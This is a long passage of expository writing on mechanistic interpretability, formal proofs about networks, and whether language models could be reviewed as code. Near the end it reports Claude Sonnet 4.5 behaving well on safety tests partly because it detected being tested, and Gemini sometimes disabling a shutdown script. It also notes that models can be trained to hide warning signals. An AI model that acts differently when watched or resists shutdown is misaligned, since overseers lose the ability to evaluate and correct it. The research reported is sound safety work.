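Tan and colleagues also replaced feed-forward layers in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured the layers separately and together. They compressed each layer's input from 1,536 numbers to 32 and its output to 8, then used symbolic regression to find eight formulas that compute the 8 outputs from the 32 inputs. The formulas and the conversions at each end replaced about 41 million weights per layer. The conversions contain around 61,000 fitted numbers.

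Some layers could not be replaced at all. The model's normal perplexity was just under 11, and formulas for the second layer alone added almost 2,000 to it. The layers in the middle were much easier, and the cheapest added only 0.44. The researchers ranked the layers by cost and replaced them in that order, starting with the cheapest. Converted from perplexity to loss, their results are:

| Layers replaced | Sum of the separate rises in loss | Actual rise in loss | Rise if the same layers are left out |
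|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.57 |

With ten layers replaced, the damage was more than twice the amount predicted from testing each layer separately. This effect is harder to see in the experiment on attention heads, because the worst-fitting heads were replaced last and would have done the most damage anyway. Here, replacing any one of the ten layers alone does a similar amount of damage, so most of the extra damage must come from replacing them together.

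One likely reason is that the researchers fitted each set of formulas to activations from the intact model. Once an earlier layer has been replaced, later formulas receive inputs that differ slightly from those they were fitted to, and their errors grow. Another likely reason is redundancy, as with backup heads. If two layers supply the same information, replacing one with a poor surrogate does no visible harm, but replacing both loses the information, even though each surrogate worked when tested alone.

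One of their controls shows how much harm unfamiliar inputs can do. The researchers kept the original layers and only compressed their inputs and outputs. For up to three layers, this reduced performance almost as much as using the formulas, so the compression caused most of the damage. With more layers, the original layers did worse than the formulas, and from seven layers on, they did worse than no layers at all.

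The formulas always did better than deletion, but they restored only 20 to 34 per cent of what the deleted layers contributed, as measured by $R$, depending on how many layers were involved. A small rise in perplexity after a single replacement is therefore due more to the model's low dependence on that layer than to the quality of the formulas.

Replacing a large part of a model requires much more accurate surrogates than a single replacement does. If 100 replacements each raised the loss by 0.01, the loss would rise by 1.0 even if the increases only added up, which would multiply perplexity by about 2.7. Researchers could instead fit the surrogates in order, so that each one is trained on the inputs it will actually receive. Tan and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the remaining weights after the swap. This would probably recover some of the loss, but it brings back the problem with the retrained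 image filters, because the remaining weights might learn to perform the replaced computation themselves. To rule that out, researchers would have to delete the same layers from another copy of the model and give it the same extra training.

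## Proving that a recovered computation is correct

Researchers have mostly checked replacements by testing them on samples, which can miss a rare failure. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it's important to be clear about what has been proved. A proof could establish any of three claims:

- The code meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what it should do.
- The code matches the network it came from, on every input or on a known share of them.
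- The network itself meets the specification.

A network with ten weights is enough to show the difference. It comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety. The network reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which in this case is simply the smaller one. One line of Python does the same job:

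```
position = 0 if x0 < x1 else 1
```

This line is easy to prove correct for any two different numbers, but the network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. When the inputs are close together, the network in effect computes $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ and answers 1 if the result is positive. The two coefficients should be equal, but training only made them equal to within about one part in 2,000. If they are 1.0005 and 1, then for the inputs 1 and 1.0002 the result is 1.0005 − 1.0002 = 0.0003, so the network answers 1, although the smaller number is at position 0.

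The proof about the code can't reveal this error because it doesn't involve the network's weights. If the code replaces the network, the proof covers what is running, but anyone who keeps the network also needs to know how often the two disagree. ARC worked out this rate of disagreement from the weights, and because the code is never wrong, it is also the network's error rate.

Even a perfect match with the network doesn't prove that a program computes the intended function. A program that reproduced the length error in Jane Street's MD5 network would match the network exactly but wouldn't compute MD5. If code replaces only part of a model, a proof about the code covers only that part. For example, a proof that Dietz and Klakow's calculator is correct wouldn't cover the learned parts that pass digits to it.

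### Compact proofs

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs based on an understanding of the network's mechanism. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to find the largest number in a list of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers got 99.92 per cent of lists right.

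The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. The 20 therefore gets about 53 per cent of the attention in the list 19, 19, 19, 20, and nearly all of it in the list 10, 10, 10, 20.

There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers. Running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list would multiply the computation by more than 64. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the list 7, 3, 20, 12, it uses simpler lists that keep the 20 and the final 12 and include at most one other number from the original, such as 7, 7, 20, 12 and 3, 3, 20, 12. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, so there is no need to check lists with four different numbers. The drawback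 is that the original counts as wrong if the network fails on any of the simpler lists.

The shortest proofs rely on the whole mechanism. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. On average, the results were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
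| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

A lower guarantee means that the proof can rule out mistakes on fewer lists, not that the networks make more mistakes, since the networks are the same in every row. The third column counts the values that someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, if the proof describes its structure correctly.

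Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this, because a tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one.

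### Why small errors spoil the guarantee

A proof is a stricter test than an ordinary ablation, because it has to hold even if the unexplained part of the network takes the most damaging value possible. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3 points, and the explanation omits 100 small terms that each change this lead by either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel out, and their total is usually between −1 and 1. But unless someone proves that they cancel out, the proof has to allow for a total of −10, which would make the answer wrong.

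A proof also loses precision when it treats related quantities separately. Suppose two quantities are always either 5 and 0 or 0 and 5. Their sum is always 5, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues found a better way to split up sums of this kind, which raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same number of operations.

They ran into a harder version of the problem with the matrix that determines the attention scores, which is a product of four other matrices. A single simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, describes the product very well. But when they approximated each of the four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

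They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, a better theorem prover wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be no short proof to find. The problem would probably be worse in deeper networks, since errors can grow from one layer to the next.

### A feed-forward layer that approximates an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a feed-forward layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their networks add modulo 59 using the pizza version of the Fourier method. Earlier researchers had established, by running every input, that the layer receives half the angle of a + b and produces the full angle, but this didn't explain how 512 neurons double an angle.

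Each neuron has an angle $\phi$ at which its input is strongest, and its output weights have an angle of almost exactly $2\phi$. The neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up their outputs is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. The curve at $\phi$ gives its height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives its width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

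$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the familiar score for answer c, without the pizza factor.

This explanation leads to a guarantee that takes far less work to compute than running the network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In the network the team studied most closely, the actual sum differs from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. The proof guarantees only that the difference is at most 48 to 70 per cent. Any figure below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something, but the guaranteed limit is still more than ten times the actual difference. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no quick way to calculate by how much.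 The guarantee also covers only this one step, so it doesn't prove that the network adds correctly.

Their analysis did find something that earlier studies had missed. The network's scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98 per cent of the variation explained compared with 86, because each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency. This adds a small term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))$, which raises the score where the pizza method is weak. For 2 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the pizza factor is only 0.22, but the extra factor is 0.90. For 4 + 4, the pizza factor is 1 and the extra factor is −1, so the extra term makes the two scores more equal.

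### Circuits with guarantees

Circuit searches such as ACDC also rely on samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs instead. They worked with image classifiers. For a circuit $C$, the full network $G$ and a chosen image $x$, they required that

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every image } z \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

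A verification program receives the circuit and the network side by side, with the same image going into both, and tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. The search deletes a component only if the proof still succeeds. The researchers then checked how many circuits from an ordinary sampling search met the same requirement:

| Images | Sampled circuits that passed | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time with proofs |
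|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Most of the sampled circuits failed to match the network on some inputs very close to the images used to find them. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but they took minutes to find instead of less than a second.

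Hadad and colleagues also studied how searches that delete one component at a time can keep unneeded ones. Suppose a circuit XORs the outputs of three parts. One part computes $x_2$, and the other two both compute $x_1$, so those two cancel out. Deleting only one of them breaks the circuit, so the search keeps both, although it could safely delete them together. The team proved that this can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, and they found conditions that ensure adding components is safe.

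These guarantees show only that the circuit matches the network near the chosen images. They don't show that the network classifies anything correctly, or what the circuit computes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle the most advanced models.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

If worst-case guarantees are too pessimistic, one alternative is to estimate the network's accuracy. ARC wants to do this by reasoning from the network's weights, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

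The ten-weight network passes this test easily. A handful of calculations gave its error rate as precisely as testing it on tens of thousands of examples would have. ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, which counts, in bits, the facts about the weights that an explanation assumes. For this network, the explanation assumes 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights, 4 comparisons between coefficients, and 2 near-equalities worth about 11 bits each, totaling 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and thinks 40 is plausibly low enough.

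Progress stops at a surprisingly small size:

| Weights | Task | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Second-largest of 2 numbers | Nearly 100% | Full |
| 32 | Second-largest of 3 numbers | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | Second-largest of 10 numbers | 95.3% | Partial |

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest number up to the previous step, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others compare the latest number with the maximum of a list that leaves out one earlier number. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and does the task better than the trained one, with 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in the handmade version, so it still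 couldn't explain the trained network.

Huang and colleagues decompiled larger transformers, but their programs only had to agree with the network on 90 per cent of inputs. ARC has to account for the network's mistakes as well, and the approximations that work for a few neurons become less reliable as more are added. ARC says that matching random sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough. In August 2026, Hilton still described this target as surprisingly difficult in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

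### Having AI extract the code and prove it safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose avoiding proofs about large networks altogether. They think the inside of a language model is too messy to verify, but that networks are needed only for learning, and ordinary code could run what they have learned just as efficiently. Their plan has four main steps:

1. AI extracts the knowledge and algorithms in a trained network and writes them as code.
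2. People, with help from AI, write a specification of what the code must and must not do.
3. AI proves that the code meets the specification.
4. A simple program checks the proof, and secure hardware refuses to run any code without a valid one.

The AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because an invalid proof will fail the check. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.

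Because the code replaces the network, a proof about the code is enough for safety. Whether the code matches the network affects only how well the code works. ARC's handmade network supports this part of the plan, since it outperformed a trained network that nobody fully understood. But its task, finding the second-largest number, has an exact definition, so people can write a better solution themselves. Nobody knows how to write a program that converses as well as a language model, so the code would have to be extracted from the model. MIPS has extracted programs automatically, but only from small recurrent networks.

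Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that their approach is the only safe one. Computers are finite, so if there is no proof that a system is safe, it must be unsafe in some way, and a powerful enough adversary might find out how. The logic is sound for a precisely defined system, but the argument leaves out the length of the proof, and a safe system could have no proof short enough to use. Running a finite network on every input always counts as a proof, but a network that takes lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 63 has more than a billion billion possible inputs.

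#### Specifications

The most basic objection is that few real tasks have a specification. Sorting has a short one: the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. But proving that a hospital's waiting list is fair would require a mathematical definition of fairness.

A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that some harms are much harder to rule out by proof than others. A programmer can prove that software will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the software won't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of harmless-looking requests, because the specification would have to describe every way other systems could fail.

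Omohundro replied that the goal is to protect infrastructure, with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys. These requirements are much easier to specify. But another commenter observed that this is only a partial solution, because a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

Proofs of correctness also have theoretical limits. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is safe. It proves that any system that is both safe and trusted will fail on some problems that people can provably solve, including some in program verification. The result depends on these strict definitions. Omohundro answered a similar argument by saying that people can design programs to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify every possible program.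 That answer works for new code, but not for a trained network that wasn't designed to be verifiable.

#### Models of the physical world

A proof about physical consequences also needs a mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a framework that combines a model of the world, a specification and a verifier. Dickson objects that any such proof is only about the model. For example, engineers verified the software on the Perseverance Mars lander but couldn't prove that the lander would land safely.

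*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model can be conservative rather than exact. One can show that a machine won't overheat by proving that its temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. A rule based on this check would also block some useful gene therapies. If measurements contradicted the model, the system would switch to a simpler backup.

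One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought it absurd to claim that cautious models could be both sound and useful, and added that a real guarantee would make the monitoring unnecessary. Another asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology. The essay concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. This seriously limits its use for verifying language models, but leaves room for proofs about individual routines with well-defined inputs and outputs.

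#### AI-written proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect AI systems to improve rapidly at writing proofs. They report that the systems could prove 56.5 per cent of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites a rise from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on miniF2F, another test of theorem proving. By late 2026, AI systems had written computer-checked proofs that settled famous open problems in mathematics.

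This matters most for ordinary code. People have proved an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, correct, but it took enormous work, and AI could make such proofs routine. If researchers recover a sorting routine or an adder from a network, proving that the code meets its specification should now be the easy part. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. Mathematical results don't contradict this, because a famous conjecture comes with an exact statement of what to prove.

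## How much of a large model could be reviewed as code

A proof about a recovered adder or sorting routine covers only the adding or sorting. How much such proofs help with a whole language model depends on how much of its ability comes from recognisable algorithms rather than from facts and partial rules that have no short description. Nobody has a good way to measure this yet. Even addition, which has a short algorithm, looked more like a collection of rules in some models.

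Segerie and Bushnaq (2023), in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, debated how much of a large model could be reviewed as code. Segerie pointed out that strong chess players memorise what to do in many endgames. If a network does the same, its knowledge may have no description much shorter than the full list. Bushnaq agreed that a model like GPT-3 must store many facts, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother, but considered them the easy part because they are essentially a database. Researchers could set the database aside and study the algorithm that decides what to look up and when.

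Bushnaq believes this algorithm has a short description because networks do well on inputs they weren't trained on. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial of comparable size could also fit the training text, but it would be a lookup table and would fail on anything new. Networks can be simpler than their size suggests because many settings of their weights compute the same function. For example, the model y = abx fits data from y = 6x equally well with a = 2 and b = 3 or with a = 1 and b = 6, so its two weights do the work of one. Classical statistics charges a model with k parameters and n data points a complexity penalty of

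$$\frac{k}{2}\log n$$

Singular learning theory, which Bushnaq relies on, replaces k/2 with a number λ that reflects how many settings work equally well. In this example k/2 is 1 and λ is ½. In a large network, λ may be a tiny fraction of k/2.

Segerie thought this was one of the best arguments that interpretability is feasible, but replied that people might not be able to understand a description even if it was short. A commenter added that reducing a trillion parameters to an effective 100 million would still leave far too many for anyone to follow.

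### The case that opacity is unavoidable

In 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that any capable AI system will be hard to read. If its programmers wrote facts like "tires are usually black" directly into the source code, they would also have to write down everything else the system needs to know, and the code would become enormous and inscrutable because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and GPT-3 itself is still hard to read.

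Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984, and over the following decades its staff wrote millions of common-sense statements by hand in a formal language, each of which a person can read on its own. But everyday concepts have many exceptions, as Segerie illustrated with the old definition of a human as a featherless biped, and systems that learned from data overtook hand-written rules in language and vision. Cyc is good evidence that people can't write out enough knowledge by hand, but weaker evidence that such a collection would be unreadable, because it never became competent enough for a fair comparison with a language model.

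*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a more theoretical argument, which it describes as partly speculative. It draws on Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. A sequence's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that generates it. For example, a predictor that always predicts a repeat of the last digit is wrong at every step on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A more sophisticated predictor will also fail on the sequence produced by a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself.

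Wyeth also notes that a perfectly compressed object looks like random noise, since any visible pattern would allow further compression. Wyeth concludes that a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise too, so starting from short code might not make the result safer.

Legg's theorem concerns the worst case, whereas ordinary text isn't written to defeat a predictor. The theorem also sets only a minimum length for the predictor, and a long program can still be easy to review. A telephone directory is long and incompressible, but anyone can use it and check an entry. The knowledge in a model would be hard to review mainly if its entries interacted in ways that no one could follow.

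### Readable procedures and restricted designs

One reply to Byrnes is that people could understand how a system forms beliefs and makes decisions without reading the beliefs, just as engineers can verify a database's code without looking at its records. But a learning system may acquire new procedures as well as facts. The objective used to pretrain a transformer is known precisely: to predict the next token. Wyeth observes that this objective doesn't determine what the trained model will pursue.

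Another reply comes from computer security, where engineers usually make a system secure by restricting how they build it, and seldom by securing an arbitrary program afterwards. Short code can still be hard to verify. One procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. From 6 it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The rules are simple, but the Collatz conjecture, that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, has resisted proof for decades. Designers who want to verify a system have to avoid procedures whose behavior is this hard to prove.

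The Discrete Transformer is one network restricted in this way. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team reports progress with another restriction, training language models in which most weights are zero. The resulting circuits need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while an earlier circuit for a task of similar difficulty in GPT-2 Small used over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The comparison is imperfect because Gao's team trained new models for the purpose. A replication by another researcher also found that such circuits can be small and readable but still misrepresent what the model does.

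### Millions of connections and mostly clean neurons

Recent measurements suggest how large a readable version of an ordinary model would be. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder, then calculated the direct effect of every readable unit (tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores) on the others. This produced about 331 million connections.

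The number grows because the original model has far fewer parameters than connections. Linking each of 4,096 tokens to each of 4,096 possible next tokens takes 16.8 million connections. The model produces them by multiplying two matrices that contain only 2.1 million parameters in total, so it can't set each connection separately. Some of the connections are useless or harmful by-products, which the team calls interference weights.

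Someone who reads the model's connections like lines of code, starting with the strongest, may begin with one that only does harm. For example, when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, "E" should follow "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this connection.

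Removing the 70 per cent of connections with the least influence on the output raised the loss by 0.01. Removing 85 per cent, which leaves about 50 million, raised it by 0.07. When the team kept only 1 per cent, roughly as many connections as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of connections lowered the loss on average, which suggests the whole model has about 158 million helpful connections, over 50 times its number of parameters. Most of these help very little. The team estimates that 2.4 per cent of all connections would provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still 8 million connections, and the model is far too small to hold a conversation.

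Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would need fewer connections. Their count therefore measures only how dense this description is, and a much shorter one may exist.

The neuron studies from later in 2026 are more encouraging. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent are "not yet understood". In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found just 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used weaker tools on an older model. Cammarata thinks that many neurons seem to mix unrelated things because they gradually start responding to things close to what they already detect. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which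 doesn't contain "iy" at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features.

These figures are preliminary. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with a positive and a negative role, so even 2 to 4 per cent of the roles is about 65,000 to 130,000. The finding also concerns neurons, whereas Turner and colleagues counted connections. A neuron with one clear job is like a well-named variable, and the connections are like the code that uses it. Even with millions of well-named variables, that code could still be too tangled for anyone to review.

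### What a reviewer would need

A code reviewer has to account for all of a program, including the parts that rarely run. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range, which is also where short descriptions work best. Short descriptions therefore help explain typical behaviour, but a reviewer also has to check the exceptions. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test prompts matters. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in ten million, a million random prompts have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it.

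A commenter on Gao's essay argued that nobody can be certain of an answer about one part of a model without checking the whole model, because hidden structure elsewhere could invalidate it. In ordinary software, boundaries between functions make this manageable. Bushnaq compares looking at a network's neurons to looking at a laptop's transistors, which all seem to interact with each other. Once translated back into code, the transistors' activity separates into a browser, an operating system and other programs that have little to do with each other, and a reader can take one function at a time. Bushnaq expects that a similar translation exists for networks, but in 2023 deliberately gave no details of how to find it.

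Looking at one part of the tiny transformer alone can be misleading. One transcoder feature responds to line breaks in computer code. It depends on whether the surrounding text looks like code, and negative weights keep it off for other kinds of white space. Its largest positive direct inputs, however, come from the token's position in the text, which suggests that it detects positions. The attention heads supply an opposing position signal, and the two add up to roughly the same total everywhere. Some parts may be easier to describe in isolation. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, so the layers at least represent many meanings in similar ways.

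The reviewer also needs a limit on what the unexplained part of the model can do. In 2024 Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying neurons directly avoids this kind of error, because they are the network's own parts, but descriptions of them are still incomplete. When Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to simulate neurons in their high-activation range, the simulations repaired 73 per cent of the damage from deleting the neurons, measured against the most that a simulation could repair.

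An average like this is a poor guide to the worst case. If the remainder changed an AI agent's decision once in 1,000 steps on average, it would change at least one decision in about 39 per cent of 500-step tasks. Proofs can set a firm limit on the worst case, but so far mostly for small networks and with a wide margin. Segerie would rather limit the damage by splitting work into small steps that people can monitor and restricting what the system can do at each step.

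### AI reviewers

Human reviewers could never examine millions of neurons, but AI agents might be able to. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions also let a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The second result is more impressive, because passages on most topics are easy to tell apart from random text.

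Reviewing each component may cost little. Hayes and colleagues paid about 9 cents for each of their attention programs. At that price, describing every neuron in Qwen3-32B would cost around $150,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Reviewing connections one at a time would cost about $14 million even for the 158 million helpful ones in the tiny transformer. Both figures are rough extrapolations from a different task, but they show that naming the variables with AI reviewers is much cheaper than checking every way they interact.

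Automated descriptions can also leave out important information. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap note that an automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. False alarms are another problem at this scale. Méloux and colleagues explain that the researchers who scanned the dead salmon got their result by making many comparisons without correcting for their number. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an AI reviewer that checked 1.6 million harmless neurons for signs of deception would wrongly flag about 80,000 of them.

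People would also have to trust the reviewer. Bushnaq worried that an AI system able to write a language model from scratch as ordinary code would be clever enough to be dangerous. Segerie replied that the same concern applies to using AI to reverse-engineer a language model.

Software reviewers usually read only the changes since the last approved version. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) proposes doing the same for models, and Shone and Dunlap have tried it by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden. The comparison also suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested had kept hazardous knowledge out of a model's answers without removing it from the model. Checking changes is much less work than checking everything, but no large model yet has an approved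 version to start from.

### Full understanding or useful answers

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete reverse engineering. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had largely stopped. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders left persistent errors, backup components made the results of interventions harder to interpret, and models that reason at length and use tools were harder to analyse than earlier ones. They also saw no sign that readable architectures would become cheap enough for leading models. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and starts with the simplest method that might work.

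Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, but partly because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this detection from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. They found the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a limited understanding of how the model worked. The DeepMind team also investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

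In a defence of the ambitious aim published a few days later, Gao compares these methods to finding bugs by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so researchers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, but Gao sees this as a reason to work towards meeting them, beginning with a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1.

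The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure thinks that full understanding is probably impossible, because no person can hold that much detail in mind. The commenter also doesn't see how the ambitious researchers would differ from the pragmatists if they settled for answers that are only more reliable. Another reader expected pragmatic methods to reach a limit, since using a warning signal to correct a model can train it to hide the signal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to pragmatists judging interpretability by whether it outperforms simpler methods on practical tasks, because the research that survives may be whatever does best on those tasks, whether or not it explains anything.

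The pragmatic aim is too modest for code review. Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, describes the hope of detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses, 90 per cent of the time, and filling the gaps with other safety methods. That could give useful warnings, but reviewers would not approve a program after skipping a tenth of it. The ambitious aim fits code review better. The neuron studies, which appeared about a year after DeepMind's announcement, resolve one of the team's complaints because they don't need sparse autoencoders. They do less to address backup components or the number of connections.

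### Faster programs for AI systems themselves

If people could turn a network into readable code, AI systems could too, and might use it to improve themselves. Segerie raised this in the debate with Bushnaq, saying that someone who had a model like GPT-5 as a C++ program could compile it and optimise it module by module. This can remove a lot of computation. In the network that adds modulo 113, for example, the feed-forward layer performs over 100,000 multiplications to do what a processor can do in a few instructions. Training can also only produce algorithms that it can build up through small improvements, so a deliberate designer might find much better ones.

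The usual reply is that arithmetic is a special case because it has exact rules and nothing more to learn. Planning may involve a search that fits in a page of code, but the search works well only with good guesses about which options to consider and how promising they are, and those guesses depend on a great deal of learned knowledge. Perception and writing seem to depend on such knowledge even more. If 5 per cent of a model's computation reduced to short algorithms, replacing that part with code that took no time would cut the model's running time by only 5 per cent. A fixed program would also lose the network's ability to keep improving through training.

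This reply seems right for most of what current models do, but it relies on intuition, because nobody has measured how much of a model reduces to short algorithms. If little does, a rewrite is less dangerous, but a reviewer could also read less of the model as an ordinary program.

Understanding how a model works can help improve AI even if the whole model is never converted into code. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases, including the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Bushnaq accepts that understanding networks would help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones, much as quantum mechanics made both lasers and atomic bombs possible. He considers the risk worth taking because he doesn't expect anyone to be able to control a system much smarter than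 people without understanding it.
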